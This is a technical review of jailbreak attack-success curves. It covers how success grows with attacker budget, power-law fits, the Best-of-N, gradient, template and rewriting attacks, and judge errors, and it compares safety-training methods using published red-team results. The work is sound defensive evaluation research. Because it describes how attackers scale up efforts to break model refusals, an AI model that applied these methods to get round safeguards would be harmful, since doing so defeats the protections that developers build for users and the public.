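# Attacker-Compute Scaling Curves as Evidence for Comparing Safety-Training Strategies

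## What is being compared, and how to read an attack curve

Companies that build large language models train them to refuse to help with serious harm, such as making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer out of a model despite that training. An attacker who can try many times, or refine a prompt over many steps, succeeds more often than one who tries once. An attack curve plots the success rate against the amount of compute the attacker uses.

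The attack curve matters when a developer has to choose between two training methods. Suppose the developer has trained two versions of the same model to refuse harmful tasks, each by a different method. Testers make up to 100 attempts at every task, and both versions fail on 40% of the tasks. This tie doesn't show which method to build on. One version may have failed on almost no tasks at the first attempt, with failures now rising quickly as attempts increase, while the other failed on more tasks at first but has failures rising slowly.

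Here, a request is one harmful task from a test set. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection. The judge is the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests on which the attacker gets a harmful answer. ASR@N is that share after up to N attempts per request, and the failure rate is one minus ASR.

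In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that the name "attack success rate" can mislead, because the rate counts goals achieved, and most attacks on an achieved goal may have failed. They discuss an older comparison on the model Llama 2 in which one jailbreaking method scored 89% and a rival 31%. The higher score counted a request as a success if the best of 392 answers was harmful, while the lower score used only one answer per request. If each answer has only a 1% chance of success, 392 answers produce at least one success 98% of the time.

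Judges also introduce errors. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true success rate, 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. Because the judge overcounts successes for one system and undercounts them for the other, the measured rates average 60% and 46%. The same problem can arise when comparing training methods, since one method may produce a model that refuses politely and another a model that breaks off into nonsense, and a judge may misread one of these more often.

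Repeating an attempt helps an attacker because models answer partly at random. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scored ten answers to each jailbreak prompt and found that, for nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest harm score to the highest. Researchers measure the attacker's budget in attempts, optimization steps, examples in the prompt, arithmetic operations or money. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea of a work factor from computer security, meaning the computational effort an adversary needs to break a system. It gives the hypothetical example of two models asked for a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth, but with a budget of ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100% for both.

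Public reporting still relies heavily on results at a single attack budget. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of safety tests, ranks 54 models by the chance of a break in one attempt. In November 2026 it put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% for chemical weapons and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7%. A one-attempt rate of 1.4% is consistent with very different curves. ASR after 100 attempts is still 1.4% if 1.4% of requests always work and the rest never do, but it is 76% if every request has the same 1.4% chance at each independent attempt.

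The research organization FAR.AI instead ranks models by how much an attacker must spend to break them. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported in July that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. This too gives one point on each model's curve, with budget as the horizontal axis. When VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in mid-2026, only Anthropic's gave results at several attempt counts. Those results were for prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material the model processes.

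### The two training strategies

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, covers five safeguard practices: pre-training data filtering, post-training, monitoring, access control, and pre-release evaluation. Both strategies belong to post-training, which adjusts a model after it has learned to predict text. A product may also have monitoring, so an attack on it would test the monitoring as well as the training.

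Data-coverage training adds examples of harmful inputs or attacks, paired with safe responses, in the hope that the model will also refuse inputs it wasn't trained on. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) describes training a model this way to draft an answer and check it for harm before replying. One version was trained on 63,000 examples from a single jailbreak collection, and the full version was also trained on three other types of attack. The full version better resisted attacks that were in neither version's training data. Its training set was also larger, at about 80,000 examples, but as few as 500 had already produced strong resistance, so the variety of attacks is the more likely cause. When the attacks are prompts, adversarial training automates the same approach by generating attacks against the model as it trains.

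Mechanism-targeting training acts on a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it reads and writes. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known example, circuit breaking. This method feeds harmful text to both the model in training and a frozen copy of the original, and penalizes the model in training as long as its representations point in a similar direction to the copy's. On harmless text, it penalizes any distance between the two models' representations, which preserves ordinary abilities. Its appeal is that developers need examples covering only a well-defined set of harmful outputs and don't have to foresee every input that might lead to harm. Safety-training strategies use their examples for different purposes, and researchers have asked since 2024 whether that difference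 affects the slope of the attack curve.

### Slope and height on logarithmic axes

Hughes and colleagues attacked each request with up to 10,000 randomly varied versions of its wording, a procedure called Best-of-N sampling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, gave harmful answers to 0.6% of requests when asked once in plain words, to 41% within 100 varied attempts and to 78% within 10,000. Across the models they tested, the growth came close to a power law:

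−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

The left side uses the natural logarithm. It is large when the attack rarely succeeds and zero when it always succeeds. Taking logarithms again gives log(−log(ASR)) = log a − b log N, so −log(ASR) plotted against N is a straight line on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiples, such as 1 to 10 and 10 to 100. The exponent b is how steeply the line falls. The constant a is the line's height at one attempt, and log a is the intercept. Using a different base for the logarithm of ASR would change a but not b.

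The table again compares the two invented versions, A and B, that tie at 100 attempts. Its last column shows what happens if further training doubles A's constant a and leaves its exponent unchanged.

| Attempts (N) | A: −log(ASR) | A: ASR | B: −log(ASR) | B: ASR | A with a doubled: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.78 | 0.3% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 10% | 1.45 | 23% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 40% | 0.92 | 40% | 16% |
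| 1,000 | 0.36 | 69% | 0.58 | 56% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 86% | 0.36 | 69% | 75% |

A has an exponent of 0.4, so every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies its −log(ASR) by about 0.40. B has an exponent of 0.2, so its multiplier is about 0.63. A larger b therefore favors the attacker, although a steep line can sound like strong performance. The defender wants a large a and a small b, so "a better exponent" here always means a smaller one. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) plots ASR itself on the vertical axis, so its lines rise, but a smaller slope is still better for the defender.

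The intercept and the exponent affect the number of attempts an attacker needs in different ways. Doubling a multiplies that number by 2^(1/b), which is about 5.7 for A, at any target success rate. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reported a delay of this general kind, where training a model to refuse one long-prompt attack only lengthened the prompt the attack needed. A smaller exponent gives the defender an advantage that grows with the target success rate. To reach 69%, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts against A and 10,000 against B. To reach 90%, the attacker needs about 22,000 and 5 million, provided that both lines stay straight that far.

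Real curves are less regular. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for very strong prompt injections against a late-2025 model: 4.7% success with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. These give −log(ASR) values of 3.06, 1.09 and 0.46, so the slope is 0.45 over the first tenfold increase in attempts and 0.37 over the next. If the vertical axis instead shows the attack's failure rate (1 − ASR), the slopes are 0.16 and 0.25, so the exponent appears to grow rather than shrink. The two measures are nearly equal when ASR is close to 100%, but at lower ASRs an exponent from one can't be compared with an exponent from the other.

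Hughes and colleagues found similar slopes for many of their models but widely different intercepts. This suggests that the models differed mostly in how well they resisted at small budgets, and much less in how fast that resistance fell as the budget grew. Those models are from 2024 or earlier, so the result is historical. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, has since challenged the idea of a fixed exponent after finding that the exponent drifted as N grew in tests on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. An exponent is therefore best quoted with the range of budgets over which it was measured.

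### Three meanings of "this strategy scales"

Saying that a safety-training strategy scales can mean that it stays effective as the attacker's budget grows, as the model grows, or as the defender puts in more effort. Howe and colleagues varied all three separately, mostly on text classifiers such as spam filters. More attack compute smoothly raised the attacks' success rate, whether or not the model had adversarial training.

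Increasing model size improved robustness less dependably. Without safety training, one family's spam classifiers became easier to attack when their size rose from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Ehghaghi and colleagues later compared Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. Breaking half the requests took 20 times more compute on the larger model with an attack that uses the model's own gradients, but only 2.8 times more with an attack that uses ready-made templates. Part of any such increase arises because a larger model takes more compute to run. The models in both comparisons were released before 2025, so these figures are also out of date, but the method still applies.

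The defender's effort can mean more examples, more rounds of training or more compute. In the experiments of Howe and colleagues, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. But at every model size in their main comparison, doubling the compute for adversarial training increased the compute the attacker needed by less than a factor of two. Extra effort can also help against one attack and hurt against another. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, before and after additional reinforcement learning for safety. With ten steps allowed, the success rate of an attack in which a second model rewrites the prompt fell from 98% to 75%, while the success rate of the gradient attack rose from 36% to 67%.

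An attack curve directly measures only the first meaning, because it tests one finished model while varying how much compute the attacker uses. To learn whether a strategy keeps working on larger models, a developer has to apply it at several model sizes, draw a curve for each, and see how a and b change. To learn how much more training effort helps, the developer has to draw a curve after each of several amounts of training. Version B's exponent is 0.2, but it might be 0.4 if the developer repeated the same training on a model ten times the size, and no number of further attempts against the small model would reveal this.

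## Choosing the attacks and the unit of budget

To draw an attack curve, testers must choose an attack and a unit of budget for the horizontal axis. Either choice can change which of two training methods looks better, and switching units can change the curve's exponent even for the same model.

### Attempts, steps, examples and money

The simplest unit is the attempt, which is one prompt sent to the target (the model under attack) and one answer back. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for preferring it. Every attack on a closed model has to query the target, whereas only some attacks use a second model. Companies limit and monitor queries, so they are scarce for a real attacker. Outsiders can also count queries, but they can only guess how much computation a closed model does.

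He and colleagues gave 11 attacks a shared budget of up to 100 attempts per request. On Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, an attack that explores a tree of rewritten prompts led Best-of-N sampling by 60.5% to 43.5% after five attempts. After 100 attempts, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Its final lead was larger on two open models that OpenAI released in 2025, at 92.0% to 58.0% and 71.0% to 22.5%. A developer who picks the strongest attack from a test at five attempts may therefore pick one that is weak at larger budgets.

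Counting attempts leaves out the work an attacker does between them. The attack that needed the fewest attempts, 3.9 per request on average, often called a second model many times to rewrite and screen a prompt before sending it. He et al. count those calls separately and found that no existing attack driven by a language model needed both few attempts and few calls. They then built one that came closer, with an 85% success rate on GPT-5, a 2025 model, within 20 attempts and about seven calls to the attacker model per request.

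An optimization step is one round in which an attack tries to improve its prompt. The amount of work in a step varies greatly between attacks, so equal numbers of steps can't be treated as equal budgets. A rewriting attack uses a second model to write one new version of the prompt, while a gradient attack uses the target's weights to calculate which changes look promising and then tests many of them.

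Some attacks instead fill a single prompt with examples of a model complying, as in Anthropic's 2024 work on many-shot jailbreaking. The natural unit is the number of examples, since the prompt counts as one attempt whether it holds five or 500. This unit doesn't reflect how long each example is, and the curve has to stop when the prompt reaches the model's maximum length.

Measuring the budget in dollars accounts for the length of each attempt. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At those prices, an attempt with a 100-token prompt and a 300-token answer costs about 1.3 cents, so 10,000 attempts cost $128. Adding 100 examples of 200 tokens each to the prompt raises the cost of one attempt to about 17 cents. But prices also change for reasons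 unrelated to safety. Anthropic charges twice as much for the same model in a faster mode, and it priced version 5.2 below version 5.1, so the same budget buys more attempts even if safety hasn't changed. Token costs also exclude the accounts an attacker loses to bans.

The attacker's skill is harder to express as a budget. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models, with up to 25 attempts per request. Attack success followed an S-shaped curve in the gap between the two models' benchmark scores, and fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Some models were far from the curve, and a general benchmark is only a rough proxy for skill at jailbreaking. The capability gap also doesn't measure how long the attacker keeps trying. Still, given this result, "100 attempts" doesn't fully describe a budget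 unless the tester names the attacker model.

He et al. dealt with this by using the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for every attack that needed an attacker model, and repeating the tests with a second model. Companies now have much stronger attackers. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained specifically to find weaknesses in its other models. Neither the number of attempts nor the compute used to run each one includes the compute used to train such an attacker.

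### Counting arithmetic operations

Floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs, put different kinds of attack on one scale. Ehghaghi and colleagues use a standard approximation: running a model once over a text takes about 2PL operations, where P is the model's number of parameters and L is the number of tokens. They apply it to a rewriting attack, a gradient attack that adjusts a short string of tokens added to the request, and a template attack, which puts the request into a ready-made wording. The costs per step are:

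- Template = 2 × P(target) × L(answer) + 2 × P(judge) × L(judge's input)
- Rewriting = template cost + 2 × P(attacker) × L(attacker's input and output)
- Gradient = template cost + 131 × 2 × P(target) × L(prompt)

The factor of 131 covers the candidate prompts that the gradient attack tests in each step and the calculation of the gradient.

Suppose the target and the judge each have 8 billion parameters. Ehghaghi and colleagues give ranges for the average lengths, with midpoints of 250 tokens for an answer, 2,000 for the judge's input and 100 for the prompt. Generating the answer takes 2 × 8 billion × 250 = 4 trillion operations (4 TFLOPs), and judging it takes 32 TFLOPs, so a template step takes 36 TFLOPs. If a 7-billion-parameter attacker reads and writes 500 tokens in total, a rewriting step takes 43 TFLOPs. A gradient step takes 246 TFLOPs, 6.8 times as much as a template step.

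The published totals give nearly the same ratio but are much lower. To break half the requests on an 8-billion-parameter model without safety training, the template attack took 9.2 TFLOPs and the gradient attack 59.3, a ratio of 6.4. Each total is about a quarter of the compute calculated above for a single step of that attack, and an attack can't take less than one step. The paper may give its lengths in characters rather than tokens, which would explain the gap because an English token averages about four characters. Either way, its ratios between attacks are safer to use than its absolute totals.

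Even the ratios depend on which compute the tester counts toward the attacker's budget. In the template attack, the judge accounts for 32 of the 36 TFLOPs. Attackers who read the answers themselves don't need a judge, and without one a gradient step takes about 53 times as much compute as a template step.

The judge's fixed compute also affects comparisons between model sizes. By the formulas above, each gradient step takes 4.8 times as much compute on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as on the 0.5-billion one, while each template step takes only 1.1 times as much. Size did help, but the 20-fold and 2.8-fold increases mentioned earlier correspond to only about four times as many gradient steps and two and a half times as many template steps. Howe and colleagues reduce this problem by expressing attack compute as a share of the compute used to pretrain the target.

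He et al. object to using FLOPs as the main unit for closed models because they are hard to estimate and because a single total treats queries to a monitored service as interchangeable with computation on the attacker's own machine. An attacker may have plenty of local compute but be able to make few queries.

### When the unit changes the exponent

If every attempt costs the same amount c, a total cost of C buys N = C/c attempts. Substituting this into the power law gives

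−log(ASR) = aN^(−b) = (ac^b)C^(−b)

The exponent is still b, and only the height of the line has changed. Two versions of one model have the same number of parameters, so a developer comparing them under one attack usually gets the same exponents whether the budget is measured in attempts or in FLOPs.

This does not hold when later attempts use more compute than earlier ones. If a rewriting attack reprocesses its entire history before each new attempt, the total number of tokens grows roughly with the square of N, and the exponent measured in FLOPs is half the exponent measured in attempts. Version A from the earlier table, with an exponent of 0.4, would appear to have version B's exponent of 0.2. Ehghaghi and colleagues avoid this problem because their attacker receives only the latest prompt, the answer and the judge's verdict.

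A risk-compute curve plots the share of requests broken within a given number of steps against the average FLOPs used per request. Because the attack on a request stops as soon as it succeeds, the average compute used grows more slowly than the budget allowed. In the tests by He and colleagues, Best-of-N sampling was allowed 100 attempts per request on Llama 3.1 8B but used 27.4 on average. More attacks stop early on a weaker model, which compresses its curve along the horizontal axis and makes it look steeper. To compare exponents, it is better to plot success against the budget allowed and report the average compute used separately.

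### Three attacks on the same models

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten open models from three families, allowing attacks up to ten steps per request. They used 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, and repeated each test with ten random seeds. They summarize each curve mainly by compute to 50% risk, which is the average compute used at the smallest tested budget where attacks succeed on at least half the requests. The table gives their HarmBench results for two of the families. Each cell shows ASR after ten steps, with compute to 50% risk in TFLOPs in brackets.

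| Model | Template attack | Rewriting attack | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before post-training | 100% (9.2) | 100% (11.2) | 100% (59.3) |
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised stage | 50% (52.4) | 42% (not reached) | 31% (not reached) |
| Tulu 3 8B, preference stage | 67% (40.9) | 75% (79.9) | 52% (521.2) |
| Tulu 3 8B, final stage | 90% (25.7) | 79% (72.4) | 54% (503.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% (21.2) | 98% (31.3) | 36% (not reached) |
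| Qwen3-4B with safety training | 83% (24.5) | 75% (44.8) | 67% (189.0) |

The two Qwen3 rows include the opposite results mentioned earlier, where safety training helped against the rewriting attack and hurt against the gradient attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, which consisted of attacks in ordinary language. The gradient attack produces odd strings of tokens unlike anything in that data. This matters for any comparison between data-coverage and mechanism-targeting training, because a test that resembles one method's training examples will favor that method.

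Under the rewriting attack, the two Qwen3 curves also cross. The original model resisted better than the safety-trained version at low compute but worse at higher compute. The crossing of versions A and B in the invented example can therefore happen with real models. But ten steps cover only one factor of ten on a logarithmic axis, which is too short a range to establish that the safety-trained version has a smaller exponent.

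The results also depend on which requests are tested. Under the template attack, the compute needed to break half the requests on the safety-trained Qwen3 varied about fivefold between categories of harm. Safety training made the attack less efficient for harassment and misinformation but more efficient for cybercrime, illegal activities, and chemical and biological harm. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the training data covered some categories much more than others. A single curve for all categories could hide a poor result in the ones that worry developers most.

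Tulu 3 dates from 2024, so its scores are out of date, but its four stages show how later training can undo earlier safety gains. In the supervised stage, the model learns to imitate example answers. In the preference stage, it learns which of two answers is better, and in the final stage, it is rewarded for answers that a program can check. The supervised version resisted all three attacks best. By the final stage, the template attack's success rate had risen from 50% to 90%. If a developer applies one safety method before these later stages and another after them, the order of training could explain any difference between the two curves.

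None of the three attacks was redesigned with knowledge of the defense. Ehghaghi and colleagues expect that such adaptive attacks would make the models look less robust.

### Curves that level off

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) measures the compute used by four kinds of attack in FLOPs: optimizing a prompt, having a model refine its own prompt, sampling many versions and keeping the best, and evolving prompts with a genetic algorithm. It fits the results with a saturating exponential, which rises quickly at first and then flattens. A power law would instead assume that more budget keeps helping the attacker in the same regular way. Prompting-based attacks generally achieved more success per FLOP than optimization did, and it was typically easier to get answers to requests for misinformation than to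 other requests.

For a success rate, the usual saturating exponential is

ASR = M(1 − e^(−C/K))

Here C is the attacker's budget, M is the ceiling that the success rate approaches, and K is the budget at which the success rate reaches 63% of that ceiling.

The exponent of a curve of this kind changes with the budget. As before, the exponent is the slope of −log(ASR) on logarithmic axes. With a ceiling of 80%, it is 0.37 at one-tenth of K, where ASR is 8%, 0.85 at K, where ASR is 51%, and 0.15 at five times K, where ASR is 79%. If two training methods produced curves of this shape, a difference between their measured exponents might only mean that the testers had measured them at different points along the curve.

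The ceiling and K are then the better quantities to compare. Doubling K doubles the budget an attacker needs to reach any given success rate below the ceiling. This is a fixed multiple, much like a change of intercept. Lowering the ceiling protects some requests however large the attacker's budget, so it is stronger evidence that a method scales.

A ceiling on success may come from the attack, though, and another attack may exceed it. An attack with eight fixed templates runs out after eight attempts. Ehghaghi and colleagues used the gradient attack to prepare strings on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, then used them against Qwen3-8B. Success rose quickly and then flattened, reaching 15% at ten steps.

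The attack can also determine whether success grows polynomially or exponentially with the number of samples. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that adding an adversarial injection to the prompt changed the growth from slow polynomial to exponential. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) found that curves grow differently for different attacks because their per-attempt success probabilities are spread differently across requests. An exponent describes a model under a particular attack, so a developer can't treat it as a property of the training method alone.

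A developer also cannot safely compare attacks using their published success rates. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) gives the example of two attacks with reported rates of 82.2% and 88.0%, which were measured on different requests and target models and by different procedures. It reran 30 published attacks in a common setup to make their results comparable.

### Budgets in developers' safety documents

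Developers publish system cards for many new models, describing how they tested them. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, which VentureBeat included in its comparison, covered 1 and 200 attempts in coding and computer use, and 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark of prompt injections. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 replaced that benchmark because recent Claude models had nearly perfect scores on it. The new one covers 1, 10 and 15 attempts, so its curve spans a much shorter range.

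On this new benchmark, the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.2% at one attempt to 2.0% at 15, and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 3.1% to 20.0%. Opus 5 was clearly more robust at both budgets. The exponents depend on the vertical axis, as with the Opus 4.5 figures earlier, and here the axis also determines which model has the better exponent. With −log(ASR), the exponents are about 0.17 for Opus 5 and 0.28 for Sol, which favors Opus 5. With ASR on a logarithmic axis, the slopes are 0.85 and 0.69, which favors Sol because its rate grew by a smaller factor. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of training, because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and Sol through a public service that may have had some.

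Safeguards can change the curve substantially. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Only the figures without safeguards are useful for judging how the model was trained.

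The Opus 5 card also reports tests with 200 attempts per scenario, where a scenario is one task containing a hidden instruction. With extended reasoning and no additional safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded in coding and 0.54% in computer use. But at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of 40 coding scenarios and in only 1 of 14 computer-use scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in about two-thirds of the scenarios in each setting. A success rate averaged over attempts therefore can't replace a curve, even with many attempts.

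These 200 attempts also don't include some of the attacker's work. For the coding test, the attacker had already practiced on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models. Anthropic calls its setup deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually can't rehearse on the system they want to break. A curve that excludes this practice understates the total effort behind each success.

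## Measuring repeated sampling and estimating the exponent

Best-of-N sampling is the easiest attack to estimate an exponent for. Each attempt uses about the same amount of compute and doesn't depend on the results of earlier attempts, so simple probability explains much of the curve's shape.

### From attempts to a curve

Hughes and colleagues established the usual procedure in December 2024. For each of 159 requests, a program randomly changed the text while keeping it readable, sent it to the target, and passed the answer to a judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The program repeated this with new changes until the judge classified an answer as harmful or the program reached 10,000 attempts. The record for each request is a run of failures, usually ending in one success.

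The success rate rose much more slowly when the researchers sent each request up to 500 times without the random changes. Varied text prompts that had worked once worked only about 30% of the time when sent again. A request's per-attempt success probability, p, therefore averages over both the random choice of wording and the randomness in the model's answers. Testers comparing two versions of a model need to vary the wording in the same way for both, or the exponents may differ for that reason alone.

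The judge's mistakes also matter more in long runs. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that never really breaks has a 63% chance of counting as broken after 10,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues filtered out answers that were very short or only restated the request, and read every remaining answer the judge had flagged.

Reading the answers by hand caused a smaller error in the other direction. The program had already stopped at the false alarm, so the request counted as unbroken even though more attempts might have broken it. The researchers think this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flatten at large N. Testers can avoid the problem by resuming the attack after each false alarm.

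A single run depends heavily on luck, so Hughes and colleagues resampled the recorded attempts. For each request, they drew attempts at random from its record, without replacement, until they drew the success. A request that first broke on attempt 400 therefore has a one-in-four chance of breaking within the first 100 draws. Repeating this for every request gives one simulated run, and averaging 100 simulated runs gives ASR@N for each N.

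The last step is to fit −log(ASR) = aN^(−b). The researchers chose values of N evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, because otherwise most points would crowd together at large N. They dropped the first five points and fitted a straight line to log(−log(ASR)) against log N.

### Forecasting from a tenth of the attempts

The table shows a simplified version of this fit for six models, based on their published success rates. The fit estimates the exponent from ASR@100 and ASR@1,000, then extends the line to 10,000 attempts.

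| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | Exponent | Forecast ASR@10,000 | Measured ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 85.1% | 0.44 | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 84.8% | 0.40 | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 74.4% | 0.38 | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4% | 41.6% | 0.29 | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 62.7% | 0.28 | 78.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1% | 29.6% | 0.26 | 50.8% | 49.7% |

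For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log(ASR) falls from 0.887 at 100 attempts to 0.467 at 1,000, a factor of 1.90. The exponent is the base-10 logarithm of 1.90, or 0.28. Dividing by 1.90 again gives 0.246 at 10,000 attempts, for a predicted ASR of e^(−0.246), or 78.2%.

These forecasts look more accurate than they should because the rates at 100 and 1,000 attempts come from resampling the full record, so they already reflect requests that succeeded only after several thousand attempts. Hughes and colleagues ran a fairer test by fitting the line to only the first 1,000 attempts, then forecasting the success rate at 10,000 attempts for text and at 7,200 for images and speech. The mean error was 4.6 percentage points overall, with 4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech.

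The forecasts were consistently too low for models with a high final attack success rate, partly because resampling gave a success probability of zero to any request that had not yet succeeded. When the researchers gave each of these requests a small random probability instead, the error fell from 5.0 to 3.3 points for GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But for image attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the new forecasts were too high by 32 and 26 points. The forecast therefore depends heavily on what the tester assumes about requests that have never succeeded.

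Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, refitted the text results for the same six models and found exponents from 0.26 to 0.49 and values of a from 2.6 to 6.3. The largest exponent is nearly twice the smallest, although Hughes and colleagues had described the slopes as consistent for many models. To halve −log(ASR), an attacker needs about 4 times as many attempts at an exponent of 0.49 and about 15 times as many at 0.26.

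The refitted exponents are also up to 0.05 higher than those in the table, even though the attacks are the same. This is probably because Schaeffer and colleagues minimized the error in −log(ASR) itself, which gives more weight to small N, where that quantity is largest. So a gap of 0.05 between two papers' exponents may come from the fitting method alone. The exponents are now historical, but later work has explained where the power law comes from and improved the forecasts.

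### Where the power law comes from

If attempts are independent, a request survives N of them only by surviving each one. Its failure rate is

1 − ASR = (1 − p)^N

The chance that every attempt on a request fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, much faster than a power law. If each attempt has a success probability p of 1%, the chance that all of them fail is 37% after 100 attempts but only 0.004% after 1,000. Schaeffer and colleagues found this exponential fall for individual requests in the data from 2024, even though the average over requests followed a power law for most models.

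The power law comes from averaging over requests of very different difficulty. If half the requests in a test set have a p of 10%, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on, the failure rate is 65% after 10 attempts, 33% after 100, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. It halves with each tenfold increase in attempts, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.30. The attacker has already begun to break requests at the next level of difficulty by the time nearly all those at the current level are broken.

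The average would also fall exponentially if every request had the same p, or if the probabilities varied but none was below some minimum, such as 1%. A power law requires some requests to have probabilities arbitrarily close to zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues turned this into a theorem about the density of p, written f(p), which describes how common each value of p is across requests. Suppose that for p close to zero the density is approximately

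f(p) ≈ Cp^(b−1)

where C and b are positive constants. Then for large N,

−log(ASR@N) ≈ CΓ(b)N^(−b)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For a given b, Γ(b) is a constant. The converse of the theorem also holds under mild conditions, so a power law with exponent b at large N implies a density of this form near zero.

The proof rests on a short calculation. The average failure rate is the integral of (1 − p)^N f(p) over all values of p. When N is large, only requests with a very small p contribute much, and for those (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np). Substituting u = Np gives

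∫ e^(−Np) Cp^(b−1) dp = CN^(−b) ∫ e^(−u) u^(b−1) du = CΓ(b)N^(−b)

This is the failure rate, which is nearly equal to −log(ASR) once ASR is close to 100%.

The requests that survive N attempts are mostly those with a p below about 1/N. The exponent measures how quickly such requests become rarer as N grows. With an exponent of 0.4, 40% of the requests with a p below 0.1% also have a p below 0.01%, compared with 63% for an exponent of 0.2. A smaller exponent means more of the surviving requests are far harder to break than the ones the attacker has just broken.

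Even a large improvement in safety may leave the exponent unchanged. If training divides every p by ten, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to reach any given success rate, but the new curve has the same slope at large N. To halve the exponent from 0.4 to 0.2, training would have to square the small probabilities, so that 1% became 0.01% and 0.1% became 0.0001%. This would reduce p by the largest factor on the requests that were already hardest to break.

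The test set also affects the exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because people design benchmarks to cover a wide range of difficulty. Removing the hardest requests from a test set would make the curve fall faster without any change in the model.

Hughes and colleagues also found that the same requests tended to be hard for most models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. A comparison of two training methods therefore needs to use the same requests for both, and an exponent estimated on HarmBench may not carry over to a different set.

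### Estimating the probabilities instead of the line

Since the distribution of p determines the curve, testers can estimate that distribution first and calculate the curve from it. This requires a different kind of record, because stopping at the first success saves attempts but gives little information about p. In their revised forecasts, Hughes and colleagues estimated p as one divided by the number of attempts a request took to succeed. For a request with a true p of 1%, that estimate averages 4.7%, because a few requests succeed early by chance and pull the average up.

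Making a fixed number of attempts, n, on every request and counting the successes, k, gives a better record. We can then estimate the share of requests broken within N attempts without assuming anything about the distribution, as long as N is no larger than n. For each request, the estimate is the chance that N attempts picked at random from the n include at least one success. If one of 100 attempts succeeded, the estimated chance of breaking the request within 50 attempts is 50%. Treating the per-attempt success rate, p, as exactly 1% gives 39.5% instead, and Schaeffer and colleagues show by simulation that this shortcut is biased.

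For N larger than n, testers have to extrapolate. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why fitting a straight line is a poor way to do so. One is that ordinary regression treats the points on the curve as independent, but they all come from the same attempts. For a request with some successes and some failures, the estimate at one value of N fixes the estimates at all the others. A curve with 100 points therefore contains fewer than 100 independent observations, and the usual margin of error for the slope is too small.

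The points also differ greatly in precision. For 100 attempts on a request with a p of 1%, the formulas that Kazdan and colleagues derive give a standard deviation of 1 percentage point for the estimate of ASR@1 and 48 percentage points for the estimate of ASR@100. Ordinary regression gives both estimates the same weight.

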